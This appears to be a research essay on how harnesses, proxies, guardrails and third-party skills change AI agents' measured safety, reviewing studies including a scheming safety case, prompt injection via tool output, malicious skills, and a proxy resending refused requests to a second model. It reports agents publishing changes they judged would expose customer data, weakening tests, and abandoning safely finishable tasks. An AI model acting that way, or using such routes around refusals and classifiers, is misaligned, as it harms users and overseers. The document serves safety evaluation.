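**Safeguards.** Suppose the developer admits that the model could attack a network but claims that its classifiers would stop it. That claim depends mainly on whether each request reaches the classifiers in a form they can handle, and less on how the skill affects the model's abilities. Requests that a proxy sends to another company's model never reach them. A guardrail may also replace names and addresses with placeholders to protect privacy, and a proxy may condense long prompts to save money. Either change could remove a detail that the classifiers need or make an innocent request look suspicious. The firm can examine the proxy's settings to find out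 where its traffic goes, but it would need tests to find out how reformatting affects the classifiers.

**Behaviour.** The developer might also claim that the agent stays within the user's instructions even when it could ignore them. The evidence comes from a sample of sessions, and a skill adds text that the contexts of those sessions did not contain. Even a seemingly harmless instruction, such as to keep working until every test passes, could encourage an agent to weaken the tests or to carry on when it should ask the user.

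Anthropic wrote the claude.ai system prompt to improve how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, and it did. Someone writing a test-repair skill has a different goal. I expect most skills to have little effect on safety, but a claim about reliable behaviour also has to cover the exceptions, and there is no complete list of contexts to test.

### How an extra check can make an agent less safe

Adding a guardrail can't make an agent less safe if everything else stays the same, because it adds a check and removes none. Suppose the developer's classifier misses 17% of the actions it should stop, as Anthropic's did in its test of auto mode, and the firm's guardrail misses half. If their mistakes are independent, only 8.5% of those actions get past both checks, but if the guardrail catches only actions the classifier would have caught anyway, the figure stays at 17%.

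But suppose the guardrail also alters the text that the classifier reads, raising the classifier's miss rate to 40%. The two checks together would then miss 20% of bad actions, more than the 17% that the classifier missed alone. A guardrail that catches half of all bad actions makes the system less safe if it more than doubles the classifier's miss rate. All these figures except the 17% are invented, but the arithmetic shows why a guardrail's own score isn't enough to tell whether the whole system has become safer.

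A guardrail could do this kind of damage by removing instructions. A filter that guards against prompt injection may delete any text that looks like a command, which might include the user's warning not to touch a production database or the developer's safety instructions.

Resending refused requests can be worse. Many firms want their software to keep working when a supplier has an outage, so they may set a proxy to try a second model when the first returns an error. If the proxy treats a refusal as an error, it will send the refused request to the second model. Suppose the first model refuses 99% of a certain class of harmful requests and the second refuses 80%. If their refusals are independent, the combined system refuses only 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%, which is less than either model refuses alone.

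A new protection also needs access to the system it protects, and it can itself fail. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. A faulty guardrail at one firm couldn't do nearly this much damage, but a widely used one with permission to rewrite or block every action might.

### Google DeepMind's safety case and RobotCorp

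In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness to cause such harm. Situational awareness is roughly a model's understanding of what it is, where it is running and who is watching it. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

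Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for laying out its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do. But they couldn't tell whether the "AI model" in the claim was the language model alone or also included a harness, memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind limited the claim to "internal deployment", and they couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. In the notation above, several entries in *c*₀ were unspecified, and without them a reader can't determine whether a changed system is still within the claim's scope.

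The reviewers also found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use. One of their reasons was that a deployed model might have tools and accumulated context that were missing from the tests.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) later tried to use DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component of a safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people in factories and laboratories, and its chief executive wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write product code. The team gave three reasons why reusing DeepMind's case didn't work.

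DeepMind had assumed that its own oversight was in place. It argued partly that people working under normal company oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. But RobotCorp would be buying the model without DeepMind's reviewers, monitoring or procedures. The team concluded that DeepMind's inability case was arguably a case about safeguards, because it depended on controls around the model. This seems right to me. A developer can easily attribute a limitation to the model when it depends partly on oversight in the workplace where people use it.

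The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", so the earlier reviewers had supplied a definition that included losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from the agent's code below $10 million, and its definition of unacceptable harm also included a single death. An argument that a model can't cause $1 billion in losses doesn't rule out a $50 million accident. The hundredfold gap depends on the reviewers' choice of figure, but RobotCorp would have the same problem with almost any reasonable definition of "severe harm".

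Both DeepMind and the reviewers had identified objections that nobody had resolved. One, which the RobotCorp team rated as highly serious, was that a harness, tools, memory or accumulated context might give the deployed model a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked.

So the team built a different case around controls. It restricted the agent to product development, added physical limits on the robots that no software could override, and designed several checks on the agent's code. It set a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, of which scheming could account for 1 in 40,000. It also defined the agent's configuration as its model version, harness and permissions. After a change to any of these, the agent could still suggest code, but it had to pass new tests before it could merge code into the product.

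This is the most practical idea in the trial for a firm with add-ons. The firm reduces what the agent may do until the firm has checked an update, so it doesn't have to predict the effect of every one. The list has no separate entry for a proxy, though, so a firm that copied it would need to decide whether a new proxy counts as a change to the harness, and I think it should.

The trial is weak evidence about how real companies would fare. RobotCorp is fictional, and four people played the roles over 12 weeks. The team had yet to gather most of the evidence for the new controls, and it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the work. Barrett also led the earlier review, so the trial did not independently confirm its objections. DeepMind had never offered its case to customers. But the point about oversight doesn't depend on the role-play, because anyone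 can check it by comparing DeepMind's assumptions with what a customer receives.

### Claims that are meant to hold in any harness

A developer could reply that this overstates the importance of the harness. If a model lacks a dangerous ability, it shouldn't matter which skill or proxy a customer adds. A good inability claim is supposed to hold despite such additions, and for some models it probably does.

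A safety argument must meet several conditions to hold after the system is changed. Goemans and colleagues say that, where the threat calls for the most thorough testing, evaluators should give the model tools, good harnesses and additional training on relevant tasks, and keep improving the setup until further effort brings little benefit. The danger threshold should be conservative, so that a somewhat better harness doesn't immediately push the model past it. After release, the developer should watch public leaderboards and developer communities for new techniques, and revise the safety argument if those techniques undermine it.

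Under these conditions, the developer has a reasonable argument that *d* is small for ordinary add-ons. The argument is strongest when the model falls far short of the threshold. If a model can't complete the first step of an attack with the best available harness and many attempts, a customer's test-repair skill is unlikely to make it a capable attacker. The developer should be much less confident if the model fails only at the last step. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret, so leaderboards will never include every improvement.

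OpenAI makes a related judgement about changes to the model itself. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers alter their safety frameworks, a footnote in OpenAI's framework covers new models made from one below its "High" capability threshold. OpenAI ordinarily won't require additional safety measures if the new model is made by distillation (training it on the older model's outputs), fine-tuning (further training) or quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely). In effect, OpenAI has placed these models within the scope in advance. That seems reasonable for quantisation, which seldom makes a model more capable, but is harder to accept for fine-tuning, which Goemans and colleagues list among the techniques that can dramatically improve performance. A developer that wanted to exempt ordinary plugins in the same way would have to explain why they resemble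 quantisation more than fine-tuning.

Some safeguard claims can also still hold after the harness is changed, such as claims about identity checks or about monitoring on the developer's own servers. However, the monitoring depends on what the proxy passes through.

GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on the AI Security Institute's hardest range suggest that it is getting harder to claim the strongest models are unable to cause harm. The RobotCorp team expects such inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems. A convincing argument that a model would behave well in any deployment would be just as useful to customers, but the team didn't know of one. Companies that build on these models therefore have to design their own controls and show that those controls work, which the team found difficult even for a fictional company.

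## Does changing the software around a model change its measured safety?

To reuse a developer's test results, a firm needs to know how much its add-ons could raise the risk, the quantity *d* in the inequality above. Researchers can measure something close to *d* by keeping the model fixed, changing the harness and rerunning the same tests. Several teams did this in 2026 and found that the average change was often small, but some combinations of model and harness did far better or far worse than the model alone.

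### Six models, four ways of asking

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on the same questions: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received every question directly in a single call, as a baseline, and then through three harnesses that follow common designs.

| Harness | How it handles a question |
|---|---|
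| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, for up to five rounds |
| Multi-agent | The model answers, a second copy of it criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise once |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and combines the results |

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A third set tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and checks that a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The first three are multiple-choice, so a program could score them. Another AI model judged the answers to the fourth.

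Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and the main analysis plan before collecting the data. The plan treated an average change within a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction as equivalent to no change. Without such a margin, a study that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. After exclusions, the analysis covered 60,112 responses.

### One extra failure in 14

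Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct and 75.0% for the multi-agent harness. Both drops were statistically detectable, but their 90% confidence intervals lay within the 2-point equivalence margin, so on average these two harnesses were equivalent to direct access.

The map-reduce harness did worse, with 68.6% of answers safe, down from 75.9%, or roughly one extra failure for every 14 questions. That figure depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce caused about one extra failure for every 5 questions on TruthfulQA and one for every 12 on BBQ, but it raised the XSTest and OR-Bench score by about 8 points. This improvement was mixed, because GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%).

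The effect also varied between models. The table shows the change under map-reduce, in percentage points.

| Model | Safe answers with direct access | Change, all benchmarks | Change, sycophancy questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | No valid data |
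| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | +18.8 |

Map-reduce makes a system much more sycophantic with Opus 4.6 and much less sycophantic with Llama 4. The five changes in the last column total +2.3 points, an average of about half a point, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

Gringras has a tentative explanation for the difference. When Opus split up a question, its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Llama 4. Opus resisted agreeing with the user on 46.0% of the questions where its sub-questions didn't mention these, and on only 18.7% of those where they did. This is only a correlation, and the two groups contain different questions.

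### Why the harness accounts for so little of the variance

According to Gringras, the choice of harness accounts for 0.5% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of benchmark for 15.1%. A developer would be wrong to cite the 0.5% as evidence that harnesses hardly matter.

The calculation compares the variance between harness averages with the variance among individual answers, which is much larger. The four pooled safety rates (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.00086. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and about 73.6% were safe overall, so individual answers have a variance of 0.736 × 0.264, or about 0.194. Dividing 0.00086 by 0.194 gives about 0.4%, close to the 0.5% from the full analysis. A harness can therefore cause one extra failure in every 14 answers and still account for very little of the variance.

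Effects in opposite directions also cancel out. If a harness made one model 20 points safer and another 20 points less safe, its average effect would be zero and it would account for none of the variance, even though both models had changed. The largest gap in the study was on TruthfulQA, where DeepSeek's score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst harnesses.

The 15.1% mostly reflects large differences in pass rates between the benchmarks. With direct access, models gave safe answers to 90.8% of the BBQ questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. A customer who has already chosen a model and a task needs to know what the harness does in that case, which neither percentage measures.

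### The missing answer options

Map-reduce did poorly partly because, when the model split a multiple-choice question into parts, the calls that worked on those parts usually didn't receive the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the harness and found signs of answer options in only 8 of the 423 inputs to these calls, although half of the questions had options. The final call saw the original question, but it had to fit the options to conclusions that the earlier calls had reached without them.

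In another test, on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras restored the answer options to every model call. Opus gave 189 safe answers with direct access, 157 under map-reduce and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore reversed 91% of the drop for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama 4. The repaired version also told the model to consider the options, so the test can't cleanly separate the effect of the missing options from the effect of splitting the task.

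The harness failed to pass on part of the user's message, which could matter in any kind of work. In the traced runs, wording from the system prompt reached every one of these calls, but the multiple-choice options, which were in the user's message, mostly did not. An instruction such as "don't touch the production database" would also be in the user's message, so the harness could drop it too. A coding agent doesn't answer multiple-choice questions, so the loss caused by missing options is weak evidence of how safely it would edit a firm's code.

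The missing options led Gringras to ask how much question format alone matters. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
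| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed scores on the three safety tests by about 5 to 20 points, as much as many of the harness effects. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions, but Opus was the least sycophantic on open-ended ones. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open-ended ones. A generally lenient judge should also have raised the factual recall score, and it didn't, but that test had only ten questions. Either way, a firm that compares its agent's score with a developer's needs to use the same format and scoring method.

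### When a reviewer makes the answers worse

The multi-agent harness resembles a safety wrapper because its second copy of the model checks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false answers. The harness's average effect was close to zero, but it raised scores by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy, and lowered them by about 7.6 on BBQ.

The loss on BBQ came from questions where the passage contains the answer, on which accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer and the right response is to say so, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%.

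In a follow-up test, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the wording of the review instructions. With neutral wording, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points in every model. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). When the passage contained the answer, models more often said they couldn't tell what it was. Strongly worded instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by up to 18.7 points (Llama 4).

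An unnecessary "can't tell" may be more unhelpful than unsafe, though BBQ counts it as a failure. Still, the results show that a reviewer can help with the problem it was designed for and worsen performance on others. A vendor that tested its product only on misconceptions would see only the improvement.

### What changed between versions

Some of the study's numbers have changed since Gringras first published it, and Gringras's blog post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, still has the old ones. The figures on the right are from the October 2026 revision.

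| | Early version | October revision |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Average change under map-reduce | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Effect of open-ended format on BBQ | +16.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Variance due to harness | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Variance due to benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Reliability of a combined safety score | 0.000 | 0.251 |

Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers labelled as Gemini 3 Pro's but produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rest were mainly empty. Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted sycophancy only 6% of the time, so removing its answers raised the average direct score on those questions from 29.2% to 33.8%.

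The reliability coefficient estimates how consistently a single combined score would rank models if the tester chose different benchmarks and harnesses. A value of 0 means the score can't be relied on to distinguish the models at all, and 1 means it does so perfectly. The blog post treated the original 0.000 as proof that no combined score could be reliable. The new estimate is 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the score could be anywhere from useless to very reliable. This uncertainty is still a good reason not to base a decision on one overall safety number, but that is a weaker claim than the first version made.

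The revision also removes an attempt to separate how much of the map-reduce loss was due to format and how much to worse reasoning. The main result, the 7.3-point drop, held after all these corrections.

While testing commercial frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on factual recall. Most of the gap came from a bug in the scoring program, which read the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. The bug affected only one framework, which tended to produce long replies, while the other tended to produce single letters. Fixing it before publication cut the gap to 15 points. Add-ons often change how an agent words its replies, so a similar scoring error could distort any comparison of an agent before and after an add-on is installed.

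The study has other limits. It measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal as stand-ins for the harms that worry developers most, and did not test for dangerous capabilities or deception. The harnesses were simple research versions. ReAct had only a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the prompt, and used a tool in about a quarter of its runs. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. With Opus's results excluded, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of the other two harnesses are no longer statistically significant.

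A small pilot suggests that results for one harness may not carry over to another of the same type. In the map-reduce design from LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, every call includes the original question. That design's score fell by 4 points on 50 BBQ questions, compared with 28 points for the study's own map-reduce version. Four points is only two questions, but the gap between the two versions is large enough to take seriously.

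### Agents that can do damage

In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 212 software tasks that each contained a risk, such as an unsafe dependency or a request to weaken a protection. Programs then checked whether the agent had caused harm, for example by sending a fake password to an outside server. An agent failed a task if it caused harm in any of four attempts.

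*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing only the harness can change a model's coding score by 34 points or more. An agent might therefore avoid harm simply because it couldn't do the task. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues paired each task with a harmless version and counted only the tasks whose harmless version the agent completed in all four attempts. They tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses. The table shows some of the results.

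| Model | Harness with least harm | Harness with most harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Mini-SWE-agent, 28.4% | Codex, 77.0% | 48.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Pi, 18.7% | Claude Code, 33.3% | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, 20.9% | Mini-SWE-agent, 28.7% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode, 56.5% | Codex, 63.6% | 7.1 |

GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the harmless twin tasks both in Codex and in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal research harness, so a difference in ability doesn't explain why it caused harm so much more often in Codex. With about 200 tasks in each harness, that gap in harm is far too large to be due to chance, though chance could account for some of the 7- and 8-point differences. Models weren't reliably safest in their own developer's harness. Opus 4.8 did the least harm in Anthropic's Claude Code, but GPT-5.6 Sol did the most harm in OpenAI's Codex.

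Feng and colleagues think the instructions in the harness are part of the reason. Codex includes an instruction to keep going until the request is fully resolved, and Mini-SWE-agent and Pi do not. In one Codex session, the model Kimi-K3 wrote in its reasoning that a change the user wanted would expose customers' data, and that it should perhaps pause. It then wrote that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out stopping to ask, and it published the change. In another session with the same instructions, it stopped. A skill with an instruction to continue until every test passes adds much the same pressure.

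The team turned off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and sandbox so that the agents could work without interruption. The percentages therefore reflect the harnesses' prompts, tools and loops without the protections that might have stopped some of the harm, and they don't describe the products as most customers use them. Replacing an entire harness is also a bigger change than installing one skill.

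In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) study a situation closer to that of a firm that buys someone else's software. They ran four of OpenAI's models in each of five chemistry and biology harnesses built by other researchers, and submitted 50 harmful chemistry requests. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 on its own gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests. The figure rose to 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent, but stayed at 2% in STELLA.

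Newer models held up better against direct requests. DrugAgent raised the rate by 70 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6 Luna, but did not raise it for GPT-6 Luna. The models were less resistant to an attacker who rewords a request after each refusal. Under that attack, GPT-6 Luna's rate rose from 2% without a harness to between 8% and 30% in the five harnesses, and GPT-5.5's rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. The CACTUS harness, however, lowered GPT-5.2's rate by 20 points under the same attack.

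Lee and colleagues used 50 requests, so each one counts for 2 percentage points, and they ran the adaptive attack only once. They also relied on GPT-5.5 to judge the answers, so some of the chemistry it judged harmful may not have been correct. These problems could make the smaller differences unreliable but are unlikely to produce a rise from 2% to 72%. The team doesn't yet know which parts of the harnesses are responsible.

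Less dangerous work shows a similar pattern. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five harnesses. The harness averages ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%, but qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four models in a harness with a reviewer, at 93.6%, and last in one where it had to search for the bank's policy, at 82.1%. Another model showed no clear harness effect, and the statistical evidence that models respond differently to harnesses was only suggestive. *HarnessRisk* (2026), which covers 128 simulated workflows and 14 combinations of model and harness, also found that safety rankings can change substantially between harnesses. The safest model in a developer's table may therefore not be the safest in a firm's own harness.

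### Searching for the worst configuration

These studies chose a few configurations in advance and measured how each performed. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, instead searched for configurations that would make an agent misbehave. They modelled their agent on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that customers adapt by installing skills and editing files that describe its personality, memory, user and regular tasks.

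Each search began with a fresh installation, one popular skill and one harmful action that the skill made possible, such as turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume. An AI model suggested ordinary-looking changes to the agent's files. It was told not to ask for the harmful action or use any form of manipulation. The agent then ran with simulated tools, and a judge model assessed its actions. The search built on the most promising attempts and stopped when it succeeded or after 125 configurations.

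Nöther and colleagues searched for configurations of 473 skills that would produce 1,590 harmful actions. They found one for 39.2% of the actions, and 75.1% of the skills could be made to produce at least one harmful action. A separate judge rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as benign, so about 36% of all the actions had a successful configuration that looked innocent. Successful configurations typically changed only two or three files.

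The agents often took an ambiguous instruction to an extreme without checking with the user, or made their own mistakes worse while trying to fix them. They were also more likely to act without permission on scheduled tasks than when a user had just asked for something. On a subset of 100 skills, telling the agent to do the harmful thing worked 1.3% of the time, and prompt injection through a tool's output worked 7.8% of the time. The search succeeded in 38.2% of cases, although having up to 125 tries must account for some of that advantage.

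These rates don't mean that 39% of customers' agents will cause harm. If each configuration independently had a 0.4% chance of producing the harmful action, the chance of finding at least one that did in 125 tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.004)¹²⁵, or about 39%. The real search was guided and the actions varied in difficulty, so 0.4% is not an estimate of the true risk. But the example shows how an agent could pass an ordinary test of a few configurations and still fail a search like this one.

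The study has weaknesses. The tools were simulated, an AI model generated the harmful actions, and the same model, Gemma 4, acted as agent, red-teamer and judge in the main experiment, although its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 98.5% of 200 sampled sessions. Success rates for four other open models ranged from 32.5% to 75.3% on a smaller set of actions, but Nöther and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models. They also tested only one skill at a time, while many customers install several.

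Average and worst-case tests support different kinds of claim. An average helps a developer predict how many failures will occur across its customers, if the tested configurations resemble the ones those customers use. But a safety case that covers every configuration within its scope makes a worst-case claim, which a single harmful configuration can disprove. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. In *CONTRA*, every attempt failed on one calendar skill, but the team had tried only two harmful actions, and a longer search might have succeeded.

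## What do third-party plugins and skills do to an agent's protections?

A skill or plugin can weaken an agent's protections, even though most people who install one only want to get a job done. This is because it can change what the model reads, what code runs on the user's machine and when the agent stops to ask for permission.

### Text, scripts and hooks

Once the model has loaded a skill, the skill's instructions act only as guidance. Destefanis (2026) points out in *Authoring Agent Skills* that the model may skip an instruction however firmly the author words it. This applies to both helpful instructions, such as "ask before deleting anything", and harmful ones.

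The model normally runs a skill's script without reading it, so only the output enters the context. The model can't refuse a harmful step it hasn't seen, however well the developer has trained it to refuse such steps. Anthropic warns that plugins can run any code with the user's privileges. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill gives the agent no new privileges. Instead, it lets the skill's author direct how the agent uses its existing ones, which may include access to the firm's files, network and passwords.

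A skill's author can also list tools that the agent may use without a confirmation prompt. The agent can still use every other tool, so the list doesn't limit the skill, though it looks as if it does. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scanning the Harness* that in Claude Code this pre-approval ends when the user sends their next message, and that the customer's own rules to deny an action or ask first still apply.

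A plugin's hooks run regardless of what the model decides. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's installation screen shows that a plugin contains a hook but not what the hook runs, so a user has to open the plugin's files to find out. An update can also change what an approved plugin does, so an approval covers only the version that someone checked.

### Useful skills and harmful requests

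A skill can make an agent less safe even if it contains nothing harmful. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models skills that described everyday workflows. They tested each model with and without the skills on 316 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, keeping the system prompt, tools and permissions the same.

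The skills raised success on the harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by 10.3 points, from about 43% to 53%. This share rose for every model on all three benchmarks. In one case, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. With the skills, it recognised the danger but still microwaved the phone.

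The rate of unsafe actions went up only when the skills were relevant to the request. With randomly chosen skills, the agents took unsafe actions on 43.4% of the harmful requests, about the same as with no skills, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. Refining the skills with feedback from harmless tasks made them more useful, but it also raised the unsafe rate by another 4.9 points.

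The team compared individual runs of one model, Qwen3-30B, with and without skills. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent took an unsafe action but never completed the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed them.

These results matter most for a developer's claims about misuse. If the developer measured refusals without any skills installed, the added risk *d* from a relevant skill could be around ten points for models like these. The study left out the strongest commercial models, which may resist better. A firm can also learn little from it about sessions in which its programmers make ordinary requests.

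### What agents do with risky skills

In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests paired with skills that are themselves risky. They collected 175,891 English-language skills from two marketplaces, SkillsMP and Skills.rest, and narrowed them down to 263 using an automatic scanner, several AI models and human reviewers. Of these, 139 are plainly malicious, such as a monitoring skill that tells the agent to collect passwords and send them to an outside server. The other 124 are risky only in some contexts. For example, one sends internal documents to an outside service, which is a leak unless the firm has approved that service.

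The team paired each skill with a harmless user request and a sandbox of fake files and credentials. Every request could be completed safely. Dummy versions of outside services recorded what the agent tried to do, and an attempted risky action counted even if the sandbox stopped it. The team also told every agent to put the user's goal ahead of the skill's instructions and to remember that the user might not know about hidden risks.

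Liu and colleagues tested 15 combinations of 13 models and three harnesses (Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code). The share of tasks in which agents took the risky action ranged from 17.1% (Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code) to 52.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI). They also measured awareness, the share of tasks in which the agent told the user about the risk, which ranged from 19.8% to 79.8%.

A warning didn't always prevent the harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned the user in 72.6% of tasks, but in 8% it noticed the risk and still took the risky action, or warned only afterwards. The team sorted the runs into five types of behaviour, plus technical failures, to capture such differences. The table shows three of the 15 combinations.

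| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the risky action without noticing the risk | 16.7% | 12.5% | 48.7% |
| Notices the risk but acts anyway, or warns too late | 2.7% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Warns the user and abandons the task | 0.0% | 38.4% | 0.0% |
| Warns the user and finishes safely | 73.8% | 36.1% | 15.6% |
| Finishes safely without a warning | 6.8% | 4.9% | 26.2% |
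| Technical failure | 0.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 took the risky action about equally often, but Sonnet abandoned more than a third of the tasks, even though it could have finished them safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished safely without mentioning the risk, so the user could unknowingly run the same risky skill again and get a worse result.

Most of the agents did worse when the risk depended on context. On average, they took the risky action with 22.0% of the malicious skills and 35.6% of the context-dependent ones. GPT-5.4 did so with only 3.6% of the malicious skills, but with 37.1% of the context-dependent ones, where it had to judge whether the user had authorised a plausible-looking step. Testing it only with malicious skills would therefore have made it look almost immune. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with the malicious skills (69.8%) than with the context-dependent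 ones (33.9%).

The type of risk mattered too. Agents took the risky action 18.5% of the time with skills that send data to an outside server. With skills that rewrite the agent's own working rules, for instance to skip confirmations, they did so 49.7% of the time and warned the user in only 19.0% of tasks. This combination is worrying for a firm that relies on the agent to ask before it acts.

To find out how much of this the skills caused, the team gave three models the same tasks without the skills. The table shows how often each model took a risky action.

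| Model | Malicious: without skill | Malicious: with skill | Context-dependent: without skill | Context-dependent: with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2.2% | 29.5% | 16.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% | 40.3% | 25.0% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.6% | 25.8% |

The skills raised the rate of risky actions by between 10 and 35 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash took a risky action in a quarter of the context-dependent tasks even without a skill, so its 47.6% rate with skills overstates their effect.

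Two models ran in both Codex and Claude Code, and neither harness was safer for both models. DeepSeek V3.2 took the risky action in 33.5% of tasks in Codex and 30.0% in Claude Code, while GLM 5.1 took it in 18.6% in Codex and 20.9% in Claude Code. These are differences of nine and six tasks out of 263. The team ran each task only once and connected the two harnesses to the models through different services, so chance or the difference in services could explain both results.

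These percentages describe what happens after a user installs a risky skill. Liu and colleagues searched a very large collection to find such skills, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary ones. Newer models are available, and within each harness the stronger models were generally safer. The exact figures also depend on the judge. Two other AI models re-marked some of the context-dependent runs and agreed with the original judge about risky actions 89.0% and 78.5% of the time.

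### How common are the problems?

Pandey and colleagues studied a sample closer to an ordinary marketplace, because they did not select skills for risk. In July and August 2026 they scanned 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and from ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw users. The scanner flagged 5.4% as malicious or suspicious. Roughly a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were security-attack tools that their developers had openly published as such.

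Powerful skills were far more common than malicious ones. About 70% of the skills could take at least one consequential action. Half could run shell commands, and 13% could read credentials. The scanner rated 1,621 skills as high or critical in exposure, a measure of how much damage they could do if something went wrong. Four in five of those showed no sign of malicious intent. More popular skills tended to have higher exposure.

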